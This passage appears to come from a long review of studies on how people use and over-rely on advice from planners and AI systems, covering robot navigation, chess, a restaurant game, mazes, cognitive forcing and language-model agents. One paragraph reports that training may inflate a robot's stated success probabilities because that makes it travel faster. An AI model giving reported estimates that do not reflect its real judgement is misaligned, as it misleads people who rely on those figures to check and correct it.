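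The label "enter the classroom to reach the goal" would be accurate but not much help, because both choices have the same purpose. The useful information is how likely the robot thinks each one is to work. For each opening, a neural network looks at the robot's camera images and estimates three things: the chance P that the opening leads to the goal, the cost S of getting there if it does, and the cost F of exploring and turning back if it doesn't. With D as the distance to the opening, the expected cost is

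D + P × S + (1 − P) × (F + the expected cost of the best remaining choice).

The calculation below uses invented distances and the probabilities from Stein's example. Suppose the robot is standing at both openings, so D is 0, and the correct one leads to the goal in 100 metres. A wasted visit to the classroom adds 20 metres, and one to the hallway adds 80. For simplicity, suppose also that the second choice always works.

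| Chance that the classroom works | Chance that the hallway works | Classroom first | Hallway first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 102 m | 120 m |
| 10% | 95% | 118 m | 104 m |

The classroom is the better choice under the robot's original estimates, in the first row, but the hallway is better under those in the second row. When someone asks why it didn't follow the hallway, the robot replies that it would have if it had estimated a much lower chance of the classroom leading to the goal (10% instead of 90%) and a somewhat higher chance for the hallway (95% instead of 75%).

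To find these numbers, the program gradually adjusts its neural network until it rates the other choice as better, then reports the changes that mattered most. This gives people something specific to dispute, since anyone who knows university buildings can see that 90% is far too high for a classroom. The meal labels in the kitchen game contained no such estimate, so people could tell from them that the planner was working on the wrong order, but not that it had misjudged how long something would take.

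Stein tested the explanations by using them to correct the robot. In simulated university buildings, the program selected the 50 trips on which the robot had done worst compared with a simple planner that treats unexplored space as empty. For one bad decision on each trip, it made the changes the explanation described. When each explanation covered four estimates, the correction succeeded on 37 of the 50 trips, and the average distance fell from 124 to 94. The simple planner averaged 85 on the same trips, so the correction removed most of the difference between the two.

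In these trials, a program that knew the correct route decided when to intervene. No person read the explanations, and Stein left it to later work to test whether people could use them to spot and correct a bad decision. Stein also warns that a robot may travel more efficiently if it overestimates the chance that an opening leads to the goal, because it is then less likely to pass by a good route. A person who reads "90%" would take it as the robot's best estimate, but training may have raised the number because that made the robot faster.

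## Chess: how skill changes the use of advice

The players in the kitchen game were all beginners and the airline pilots were all professionals, so neither experiment could compare people at different levels of skill. Chess makes that comparison easier, because many tournament players have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the usual formula for A's expected share of the points is

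1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. Someone rated 100 points above an opponent can expect about 64% of the points.

Chess also has engines, programs that play better than any person and can score every legal move. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) converts these scores into a percentile. A move ranked kth from the bottom of N legal moves scores 100 × (k − 1) ÷ (N − 1), so the fifth-best of 30 moves, which is 26th from the bottom, scores about 86. Researchers can therefore measure how good the advice is and how well players do without it.

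As in other kinds of planning, each move also creates the position from which the player chooses next. Another advantage, Narayanan and colleagues point out, is that large collections of online games make it possible to predict what players at a given level will do.

Suppose a chess engine advises a club player to sacrifice a rook because this leads to checkmate four moves later. The player needs to spot the mistake if the engine is wrong, and be willing to drop their own idea if it is right. After sacrificing the rook, they also have to find the rest of the attack, or they will have lost the rook for nothing. Greater skill should help a player find the attack and perhaps spot a mistake, but it could make them less willing to take advice.

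### Keeping one's first idea

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, studied how willing 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon were to listen to advice. For each of 20 positions from past games, the players chose one of four answers, each giving the side that stood better and the size of its advantage in pawns. An advantage of 0.7 pawns is slight, with a winning chance of roughly 60%, while 2.4 is large, with a winning chance of about 80%.

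The players had eight minutes for ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. In one round the adviser was an International Master rated 2,335, who was right on 75% of the positions. In the other it was an unrated casual player, who was right on 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. About half of the players knew which adviser they had. The others knew only that either was equally likely. One answer, chosen at random, earned the player $10 if it was correct.

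The rated players in the sample averaged 1,490, and by the Elo formula the master could expect more than 99% of the points against someone at that level, so players who knew the master's rating had good reason to follow the advice. Yet the advice helped only modestly. The share of correct answers rose from 41.2% to 50.8% in the stronger half of the sample and from 32.9% to 42.5% in the weaker half. Both halves gained 9.6 percentage points, so the gap between them stayed at 8.3 points. If everyone had copied the master's answers, both halves would have scored 75%.

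Bouacida and colleagues then calculated what each player could have scored by following advice whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were. Both groups had already gained 9.6 points. Stronger players would have gained another 22.0 and weaker players another 30.0. Stronger players therefore achieved about 30% of the possible improvement (9.6 ÷ 31.6), and weaker players about 24% (9.6 ÷ 39.6).

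The researchers added this calculation after seeing how rarely people took advice. For players who didn't know their adviser, the rule was to follow the advice if their own accuracy was below 45%, the average of 75% and 15%. Under the same rule, they would also have copied the casual player in the other round, but the calculation leaves out how much that would have lowered their accuracy. The comparison is cleaner for players who knew the master's rating. Their shortfalls were 21.1 points for the stronger half and 27.7 for the weaker half, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The experiment is good evidence that both halves under-relied on the master, but weaker evidence that the less skilled players lost more by doing so.

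Even a larger loss would not mean that weaker players were more stubborn. The table shows what players did when their first answer differed from the adviser's.

| Adviser | Players | Kept their own answer | Switched to the adviser's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be the master | Weaker half | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Known to be the master | Stronger half | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Not known | Weaker half | 64.3% | 27.3% |
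| Not known | Stronger half | 79.7% | 15.3% |
| Known to be the casual player | Weaker half | 78.8% | 14.0% |
| Known to be the casual player | Stronger half | 83.9% | 9.5% |

Weaker players kept their own answer slightly less often than stronger players, even when they knew the master disagreed, but the answers they kept were more likely to be wrong. In about one case in eight, weaker players moved towards the master's answer without adopting it, which earned nothing if the master was right.

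Across the whole experiment, players kept about three-quarters of their answers after getting the advice. This figure overstates their resistance because it includes answers where they already agreed with the adviser.

Stronger players rejected most anonymous advice and lost little accuracy on average by doing so. Alone, they were right on 41.8% of the positions, while an anonymous adviser was right on 45%. Weaker players had more to gain from the advice. They were right on 31.2% alone, so following every anonymous adviser would have raised their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

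The pilots in the storm experiment made the opposite error, but they saw the advice first, whereas the chess players had already written down an answer. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have spent time on, although Bouacida and colleagues note that it is unclear whether deciding first leads people to take more advice or less. The chess players' advisers were also human, and the players might have deferred more to an engine, since chess players have treated computer analysis as the gold standard since the program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

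### Skill and the belief that one has it

Ratings make it hard for chess players to misjudge their own strength by much. Most other tasks have no such ratings, and people who think they know the task well may be wrong. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) separately measured how well people thought they knew a task and how well they actually knew it. The 529 crowd workers in their experiment played a restaurant game in which, as in chess, each choice affected what came next.

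The player eats repeatedly with two simulated diners, and the three always split the bill equally. Lobster is expensive and hot dogs are cheap. If the other two order hot dogs, the player gets 24 points for ordering lobster and 20 for a hot dog. However, the others tend to copy the player's previous order, and when all three order lobster the player gets only 13.3. The best choice therefore depends on how often each diner copies the player. A program called the Dining Guru estimated this and recommended a dish whenever the player moved the mouse over it.

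Before the training, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind. Afterwards they took an 11-question test on the rules and on which dish to order in various situations. People who reported more familiarity tended to score lower on the test (a correlation of −0.30).

People who reported more familiarity also followed the Guru less, by 0.29 standard deviations for each standard deviation of familiarity. Skill as measured by test scores had no direct effect on how much people followed the advice. However, higher scorers kept better track of what the other diners were doing, and people who did that followed the advice slightly more.

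Participants would have done better on average by always following the Guru's advice. They made the best choice in 59% of rounds, whereas following the advice would have given the best choice in 78% when Schaffer and colleagues left the Guru's estimates unaltered, and in 60% even in the version with the largest deliberate errors. But participants' choices matched a recommendation they had opened in only 33% of rounds. There were two dishes to choose from, so someone who opened the advice every time and then chose at random would have matched it in about half. Many participants probably chose without looking at the advice, and the measure does not distinguish them from those who looked and rejected it.

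Oddly, people who claimed more familiarity also reported more trust in the Guru. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these participants were being polite, or that they thought the advice was good but believed they could do better. The questionnaire could also explain the result. It measured both familiarity and trust by asking people to agree or disagree with statements, so someone who tends to agree will score high on both. Schaffer and colleagues removed participants who gave the same answer throughout, but this deals with only the most extreme cases.

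Some participants also saw an explanation in the form of a bar chart showing the points to expect from each dish. Among the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity, the chart raised the rate at which they followed the advice from about 30% to about 40%. The other three quarters showed no significant change. Among those who reported the most familiarity, people who saw the chart knew less about the state of the game than people who did not.

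Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, seem to have found the reverse. In their online experiment, people with more expertise in the subject trusted an AI adviser less. They concluded that explanations are vital for experts and that designers may overrate the value of explanations to people with little expertise.

The two results may not conflict, because many of the people the bar chart influenced may have been among the more capable players. They had said they were unfamiliar with the game, and people who said this tended to score higher on the test. A designer who took "unfamiliar" to mean "unskilled" would draw the wrong conclusion from the restaurant game about who needs explanations.

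Overconfidence about one's general ability can't fully explain why people ignore good advice, because the chess players in Lebanon knew their ratings and still ignored the master about half the time. They may have been overconfident about particular answers, or may have preferred to make their own decisions. Bouacida and colleagues used a questionnaire about wanting control to look for this preference, but people who scored higher were no more likely to keep their original answers.

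### Telling good advice from bad

In Lebanon, players who didn't know who was advising them could guard against bad advice only by judging the advice itself. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell the master's advice from the casual player's. Players also did not follow advice significantly more on harder positions, where one might expect them to need it.

Stronger players adopted 15.3% of anonymous answers, compared with 27.3% for weaker players. Like Cook B in the opening section, they may have rejected more advice of every kind, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

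The task may have hidden stronger players' ability to check advice. Players saw only an adviser's verdict on who stood better, without reasons or moves, and had 24 seconds per position to reconsider. A recommended move gives a skilled player more to examine, because they can look for the opponent's best reply. If a recommended rook sacrifice fails to a simple king move, a strong player may see this in seconds, while a beginner does not know where to look.

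The chess experiments by Poulidis, Das and Chernova, and their colleagues did not test how experienced players respond to faulty advice, because the recommended moves came from strong engines and were good. The studies of pilots remain better evidence of how experienced people respond to faulty plans.

The restaurant game did include faulty advice, which Schaffer and colleagues created by randomly shifting the Guru's estimates of the other diners' behaviour, by up to 25 percentage points in one version and up to 50 in another. Some participants had to enter their own estimates with two sliders before getting a recommendation, and errors made them less likely to follow the advice. When the Guru did everything automatically, people followed it about as often whether or not it made errors.

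People who had set the sliders themselves knew what the recommendation should be based on, so a recommendation that kept changing would have looked wrong to them. People with the automatic version could not judge it this way unless they worked out the estimates on their own. Whether users could notice faults here depended on what the program asked them to do, and an expert using the automatic version might have missed the faults too.

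### Playing on from someone else's move

A chess player can accept advice to play a good move and still lose because they don't know what to do next. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) studied this with about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals. Of these, 36 held official master titles.

The participants played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them to the moment. In the rest, they had no help. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers explain that they compared play at the moment of the signal, on the moves that followed and over the whole game.

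Showing players the best move improved that move more than a warning did, but on later moves without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. After a warning, players also played better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help, so the later mistakes only partly offset the benefit of being shown the best move.

Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. The name fits because the advice has led the player into a position they would not have reached alone. A player who is told that a rook sacrifice is best hasn't worked through the main replies, as they would have done before daring to play it on their own.

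The researchers attribute the decline to reduced effort and interrupted thinking. Players moved quickly when the tool gave them the answer, and one participant admitted to having become lazy and trusted the signals "without calculating." Skipping the calculation also leaves a player unprepared, so reduced effort can be part of the reason a later position is unfamiliar. But laziness alone would not explain why players took longer over the later moves. They seem to have been trying to understand the position then, with less success than if they had studied it beforehand.

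What an adviser should do depends on which explanation is right. If players could have understood the position but didn't bother, a warning or a short delay might be enough to make them think. If the plan was beyond them, more effort would not have helped, and they needed an explanation or a simpler move. Researchers could separate the two by looking at revealed moves that the player would probably have chosen anyway. Those moves lead to familiar positions, so any decline in play after them would have to come from reduced effort or interruption.

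Some of the decline could also come from differences in the positions. The best move in a critical position often leads to complicated play in which one mistake does serious damage, while a cautious exchange of pieces leads to a position that is easy to play. A player can therefore make more mistakes after the better move and still have better winning chances. To show that receiving the answer harmed later play, a study would have to compare play from equally difficult positions.

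Skill made a large difference to the value of a warning. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from the warning alone, and less experienced players got a smaller share. For example, if revealing the move raised an expert's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the warning would raise it by more than 7. But experts would often have found the best move without help, so both kinds of advice may have benefited them only slightly.

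A warning works only for players who can find the move once they know it exists. It also shows a strong player where to spend time, which is information players don't get in an ordinary game. Players don't have to be willing to accept a suggested move, because they choose the move themselves. Warnings may also be better for learning. In a 12-week experiment in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students who received only automatic alerts improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also reveal the best move on demand.

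### Choosing a move the player can follow up

A weaker player gains less from a warning and may not understand what to do after the best move. Narayanan and colleagues tried recommending a different move, judging each option by how a player of that level would continue, as the opening section did for the stirring cook. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the rook sacrifice with a quiet exchange of queens.

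| Move | Chance of winning with perfect play | With a club player | With a master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the rook | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Exchange queens | 75% | 60% | 72% |

The engine would recommend the sacrifice to both players. The adjusted method would recommend it only to the master, because the club player is more likely to win after the exchange.

Narayanan and colleagues tested a framework in which the assistant replaces a limited number of a person's moves with its own instead of giving advice. It looks for positions where the move that people at that person's level usually make doesn't give them the best chances. In 600 games with 20 players, the method significantly improved the results of players with low and medium skill. For highly skilled players, it did as well as interventions based on expert play.

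One would expect this pattern if strong players can carry on with an engine's plan and weaker ones often can't. Players could not refuse the replacement moves, so neither stubbornness nor a failure to spot mistakes can explain the differences between skill levels. But with only 20 players across three levels, a few unusual players could affect the result for a whole level, however many games they played.

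### Reasons that help beginners play alone

Choosing a simpler move accepts the player's limits. Das and Chernova tried to reduce those limits by adding written reasons to the recommended moves. Their program started from the engine's score for a position, which is a weighted sum of more than 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has, how exposed the king is, and whether a pawn can advance safely to the far side of the board. The program worked in three steps:

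1. It put the factors on a common scale by subtracting each factor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated from 120 sample positions.
2. It ranked the factors by how much they contributed to the choice of move.
3. It inserted the most important ones into ready-made sentences.

A fuller version also showed whether the move captured a piece, gave check, or led to checkmate soon. Chess players care about these facts, but the engine's score did not represent them directly. Both versions could also warn players who were about to make a move in the bottom third of those available.

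The experiment ran for three days with 60 crowd workers who knew the rules of chess but were not experts. Each day they played nine short endgames as White against an engine. Every game started from a different position that White could win in fewer than five moves, and each game was limited to ten moves. Participants played the first three and last three games without help. In the middle three, one group still had no help, another saw the best move highlighted, and the other two saw the highlighted move with either the engine's reasons or the fuller reasons.

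Das and Chernova measured performance in the games played without help. The differences between groups grew over the three days. People who had received the fuller reasons won significantly more than people who had received no help and people who had seen only the highlighted move. Their moves also had a higher average percentile than those of the no-help group, but not significantly higher than those of the highlight group. The engine's reasons alone did not produce a significant improvement over either of these groups.

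The experiment can't show directly that the extra chess facts made the difference, because the group with the fuller reasons did not win significantly more than the group with only the engine's reasons. With only 60 people in four groups, it could have missed a moderate difference. The fuller reasons did make people more confident, and from the second day on, people given them rated their own progress higher than people given only the engine's reasons did.

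The facts about checkmate are still a plausible source of the benefit. "This leads to checkmate in two moves" gives the player something to look for on the next move, whereas "your king is safer" describes a position and a highlighted square does neither. Participants had to apply what they had learned to new positions, so they could not just repeat the recommended moves.

These unaided games were separate from the games with help, so they are less direct evidence about carrying on a plan than the later moves that Poulidis and colleagues studied. They also can't show how the value of reasons changes with skill, because Das and Chernova excluded people who won every game. A player who can already see the checkmate would gain little from a sentence pointing it out.

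## Mazes: when people bother to check a recommended route

Anyone with patience can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it goes through a wall. People who accept a route that does probably didn't look, whereas a chess player who accepts a flawed sacrifice may have checked it but lacked the skill to see the flaw. To find out when people make the effort to check, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze experiments with 731 people recruited online, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

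### Four exits and a line

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated adviser, which participants knew as "the AI", suggested an exit. The researchers fixed its suggestions in advance so that 80% were right, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback and saw the AI make mistakes. After that they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

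The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The explanation was the route to the suggested exit, in one of four forms:

- a highlighted line on the maze
- written directions beside it, such as "left, left, up, right"
- a highlighted line that stopped if it hit a wall
- a highlighted line that turned blue after passing through a wall

When the suggested exit was wrong, the suggested route always went through a wall. The bad advice was therefore an invalid plan, and people could spot the fault without knowing the right exit.

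### When the line made a difference

In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the highlighted line. The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions without the line. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points.

| Maze | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
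|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The line clearly reduced over-reliance in the large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that it made no difference in the small ones, where people can easily find the exit themselves, but the evidence for that is weaker. The interval for small mazes is wide enough to include a benefit as large as the one in the large mazes. People given only a suggestion also over-relied less in small mazes than in medium ones, so the line had less over-reliance to reduce.

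Another 170 people got written directions. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted line, in both medium and large mazes, and about as much as people who got no explanation. The directions described the same kind of route as the line, but readers had to match each word to a square.

Only 31 people saw the last two forms of explanation, all with large mazes. Among the 15 whose line turned blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. This 0% is the only rate of over-reliance that Vasconcelos and colleagues state in their text, and it is based on about 45 decisions, three per person. It shows that people rarely follow a route they can plainly see is wrong. The explanation is less useful as a design, since a program that can tell where its route hits a wall could avoid recommending that route.

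### What a check is worth

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by costs and benefits. People check advice when they expect to gain more from checking than it costs them in time and effort, although they may not weigh this up consciously. In symbols, a check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the error, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of checking.

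Suppose advice is wrong 15% of the time, a mistake loses 10 points, and a check always finds the error. Checking then saves an average of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. A person will skip a check that uses up 2 points, but an explanation that reduces this to 1 point makes checking worthwhile. The last two rows of the table show how an explanation can make a check use up fewer points and still fail.

| Situation | Value of a check | Cost | Worth checking? |
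|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Clear explanation | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Explanation that reveals only half the errors | 0.75 | 1 | No |
| Explanation that makes the user think only 5% of advice is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The calculation also assumes that someone who finds an error can avoid the loss without further effort. In a maze, they still have to find the right exit. If that uses up another 4 points, finding an error saves only 6, and the check is worth 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 points, which is not quite enough to make even the clear explanation worth reading.

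The fourth experiment tested whether a larger bonus for correct answers reduces over-reliance. The 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct answer on half of the large mazes and 50 cents on the other half. Four of the 16 suggestions were wrong, so for someone who could always find the right exit, checking a suggestion was worth an average of 0.25 cents at the lower bonus and 12.5 cents at the higher one. People over-relied less when the bonus was higher (an estimated difference of 0.93). The highlighted line, which made checking easier, had a larger effect in the same experiment (2.47) than the fiftyfold increase in the bonus.

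The fifth experiment measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only a suggestion, or 50 for doing it with an explanation. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25, and if they refused, it rose to 75. The offer after five choices gave a rough estimate of how much they would give up. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted line than for written directions, and about 17 more for a line in a medium maze than in a small one. These sums are small, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

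If people weigh checking in this way, they will check less as planners improve. When only 2% of advice is wrong, a check that saves 10 points on a bad route is worth 0.2 points on average, so almost any effort outweighs it. Someone who skips the check will sometimes follow a bad route, which counts as over-reliance, but skipping it was still sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) suggests judging reliance by what a person could expect beforehand instead of by how each case turned out. By that standard, people rely appropriately if they accept advice when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

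### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer. Most explanations instead describe how the program reached the answer, for example by listing the factors that counted most. This may help an engineer find a fault in the program, but a user can seldom tell from it whether a particular answer is right.

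Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI did better than either could alone. People working with the AI did better in all five cases where the explanation let them check the AI's answer. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not, and in the remaining three they did better but performed just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, and one of the five cases is the maze research.

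A route through a maze is unusually easy to check because you only have to follow it, while finding one can take a long search. Fok and Weld point out that checking is harder if the question is which of three exits has the shortest route from the start. A line to the recommended exit shows that the route works, but not that it is the shortest. They expect people would need to see the best route to each exit. Recognizing other suboptimal plans, such as the salad-first plan in the kitchen, also requires comparing them with alternatives.

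*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes an experiment on this harder problem. In its first study, 264 people tried to find the shortest paths in networks where each link had a length. They got a suggested path with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, perhaps because people had to work out the rest themselves.

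Explanations that are hard to check can do harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, including the wrong ones. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result when evaluators screened entries to a competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding a written rationale made them follow the advice more often and challenge it less when it was wrong, with no gain in quality.

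To increase over-reliance, an explanation must change what people believe about the advice, as in the last row of the table above. If it were only too much work to read, people should ignore it and do as well as they would without it, as they did with the written directions in the mazes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

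One response is to have experts do the checking instead of users. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want qualified experts to test and certify a system's performance, instead of having the system explain itself to each user after the fact. The experts' work then serves many users. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention doctors who had no time to study explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Doctors can learn from certification how often the tool is right, but they still can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient.

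### Not looking, or not seeing

People can accept a bad route because they never checked it, or because they checked it and missed the fault.

| | Did not check | Checked and missed the fault | Accepted the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Group B | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Both groups over-relied 60% of the time. A higher bonus or a quicker check could help Group A. Most of Group B already made the effort to check, so they need to know more about the task or see an explanation that exposes the fault in the advice. The pilots who studied the Texas storms and still chose the poor route were more like Group B.

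The maze results suggest that people made mistakes because they didn't put enough effort into checking. They did better when a correct answer paid more, so at least some of them could have checked when it paid less. But Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the mazes so that checking needed no special knowledge, and a larger maze was mainly more tedious.

Other tasks are hard because people don't know enough. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the reverse of the maze pattern. Explanations based on the features behind a prediction reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Such an explanation helps people who already have a good idea of the answer, whereas in a large maze people can recognise a wall without knowing where the exit is.

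Several tests would distinguish the two failures. Researchers could raise the reward, as in the mazes, and see whether over-reliance falls. They could tell participants that a route is wrong and ask them to find the fault, since more effort wouldn't help anyone who still can't find it. They could also record what people look at, or have them think aloud, as Chen, Liao and colleagues did to study how people weigh their own intuition against an AI's explanation.

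The maze results also may not extend to other tasks. Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. They saw no sign of a large effect, stopped early and did not report the figures. They think the longer passages were still too easy, because many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words. That may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

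### Making people think first

A designer can use cognitive forcing, such as the delayed advice considered for pilots, to make it harder to accept advice without thinking, rather than making the advice easier to check. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing measures on 199 crowd workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

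Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly among these three forcing measures, so the table combines them. The first three rows cover the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
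| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Would use the system often (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but they still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. They also did not do significantly better overall than people given immediate advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. With a quarter of the advice wrong, the gains and losses from forcing roughly cancelled out. If those rates held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower the overall score from about 69% to 65%.

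People found the system significantly more complex with the forcing measures. They also trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relies on user ratings could pick the version with which people catch fewer errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy demanding mental work. When the advice was wrong, forcing significantly increased how often participants got the full answer right (both the ingredient to remove and its replacement) only among those who enjoy such work, from 2% to 11%. Those who enjoy it and those who don't improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

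A person who has stopped to think may still lack the information to choose. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that measures that force people to stop and think still explain only the recommended option. It proposes that systems instead help people test their own ideas, much as contrastive explanations do.

### When an explanation is worth giving

When a planner compares plans, it can include the time a person needs to read an explanation. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) does this for robots. The robot can take the route a person expects, which needs no explanation, or a more efficient route that does. Suppose the expected route takes 6 minutes and a shortcut takes 4. The shortcut is better if explaining it takes 1 minute, for a total of 5. If the explanation takes 3 minutes, the total is 7, so the robot should take the expected route.

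The value of an explanation also depends on who receives it. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, in *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, study this with Mastermind, a game in which players try to find a secret four-colour code in as few turns as possible. A robot suggests a guess, which may be a poor one, and the player accepts or rejects it. The robot can't observe the player's trust or ability directly, so it estimates both from the player's decisions and their results. It then chooses whether to help, whether to explain and which kind of explanation to give, so as to maximise

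α × (extra progress from helping) − β × (mental effort of judging the help),

where α and β set how much each part matters. Suppose both are 1 and judging an explained suggestion costs 2 points of effort. If the help is worth 5 points of progress to a beginner, the robot should offer it. If it is worth 1 point to a strong player, the robot should leave the player alone.

So far, Natarajan and colleagues have collected data from 36 people but have not tested the robot's choices on new players. Each person played one round alone, one with suggestions and one with explained suggestions. Explanations of the most important features reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among stronger players, but only under-reliance among weaker ones. With three types of explanation and two levels of skill, each combination had only about six people, so this pattern could easily change with more data.

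The robot may also have trouble identifying which players need an explanation. As long as its suggestions are good, a player who checks each one and agrees makes the same choices as a player who accepts every suggestion without checking. Their choices differ only after the second player has followed a bad suggestion.

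## Language-model agents: judging, editing and approving their plans

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a booking system or a computer's command line. It writes a plan, usually as a numbered list in ordinary prose, and then carries it out, whereas the language model in the family-afternoon study only translated for a solver. The agent's plan is harder to check than a route through a maze, where anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The user may be able to edit the plan, approve it or stop the agent partway through.

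The idea of having people correct these plans dates from when language models planned badly. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues tested the models' plans on their own and as suggestions for human planners and conventional planning programs. They found that the models seldom produced a workable plan alone, but that their rough drafts could help a sound planner. The question for He and colleagues was whether an ordinary user could fill the sound planner's role.

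### Six errands

The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six errands with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date, but people's judgement of its plans is still of interest because the researchers knew which plans were good. The last column of the table shows how often the agent got the right result when nobody could intervene.

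| Errand | Fault in the plan | Right result without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Buy euros, then sell dollars | Both transactions are in one step | 0% |
| Repay a credit card and check its next bill | No step to look up the full card number | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A needless last step that matches none of the agent's actions | 44% |
| Set a weekday alarm, then change Thursday's | None | 95% |
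| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | None | 98% |
| Plan a week in Japan | None, but the agent usually picks the wrong itinerary | 6% |

The fault in the currency plan is easy to miss. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so the step "Conduct foreign exchange transactions" produced only the first of the two transactions. A reader would see both the purchase and the sale listed in the details and find nothing missing. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but they had to remember to apply it.

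The study had four groups, each with 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, one could oversee its execution, one could do both and one could do neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. People overseeing the execution saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, comment on it or specify a different one.

### Trust in the flawed plans

In the study by He and colleagues, all participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating of 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. The average score was 0.50. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person would also score 0.50 by trusting all six, or on average by tossing a coin.

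Most people trusted nearly every plan rather than guessing, so calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the errands with good plans and between 0.03 and 0.27 on those with flawed plans. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look reliable.

The score exaggerates some of these mistakes because participants answered a question about the outcome, but the researchers compared their answers with the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan counted as an error because the plan lacked a step, but it was reasonable to trust it, since it still worked 78% of the time. Trusting the plan for the trip to Japan counted as correct, although the agent then almost always chose the wrong itinerary.

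The currency task is the clearest case of over-reliance. The unedited plan never led to the right result, yet between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it.

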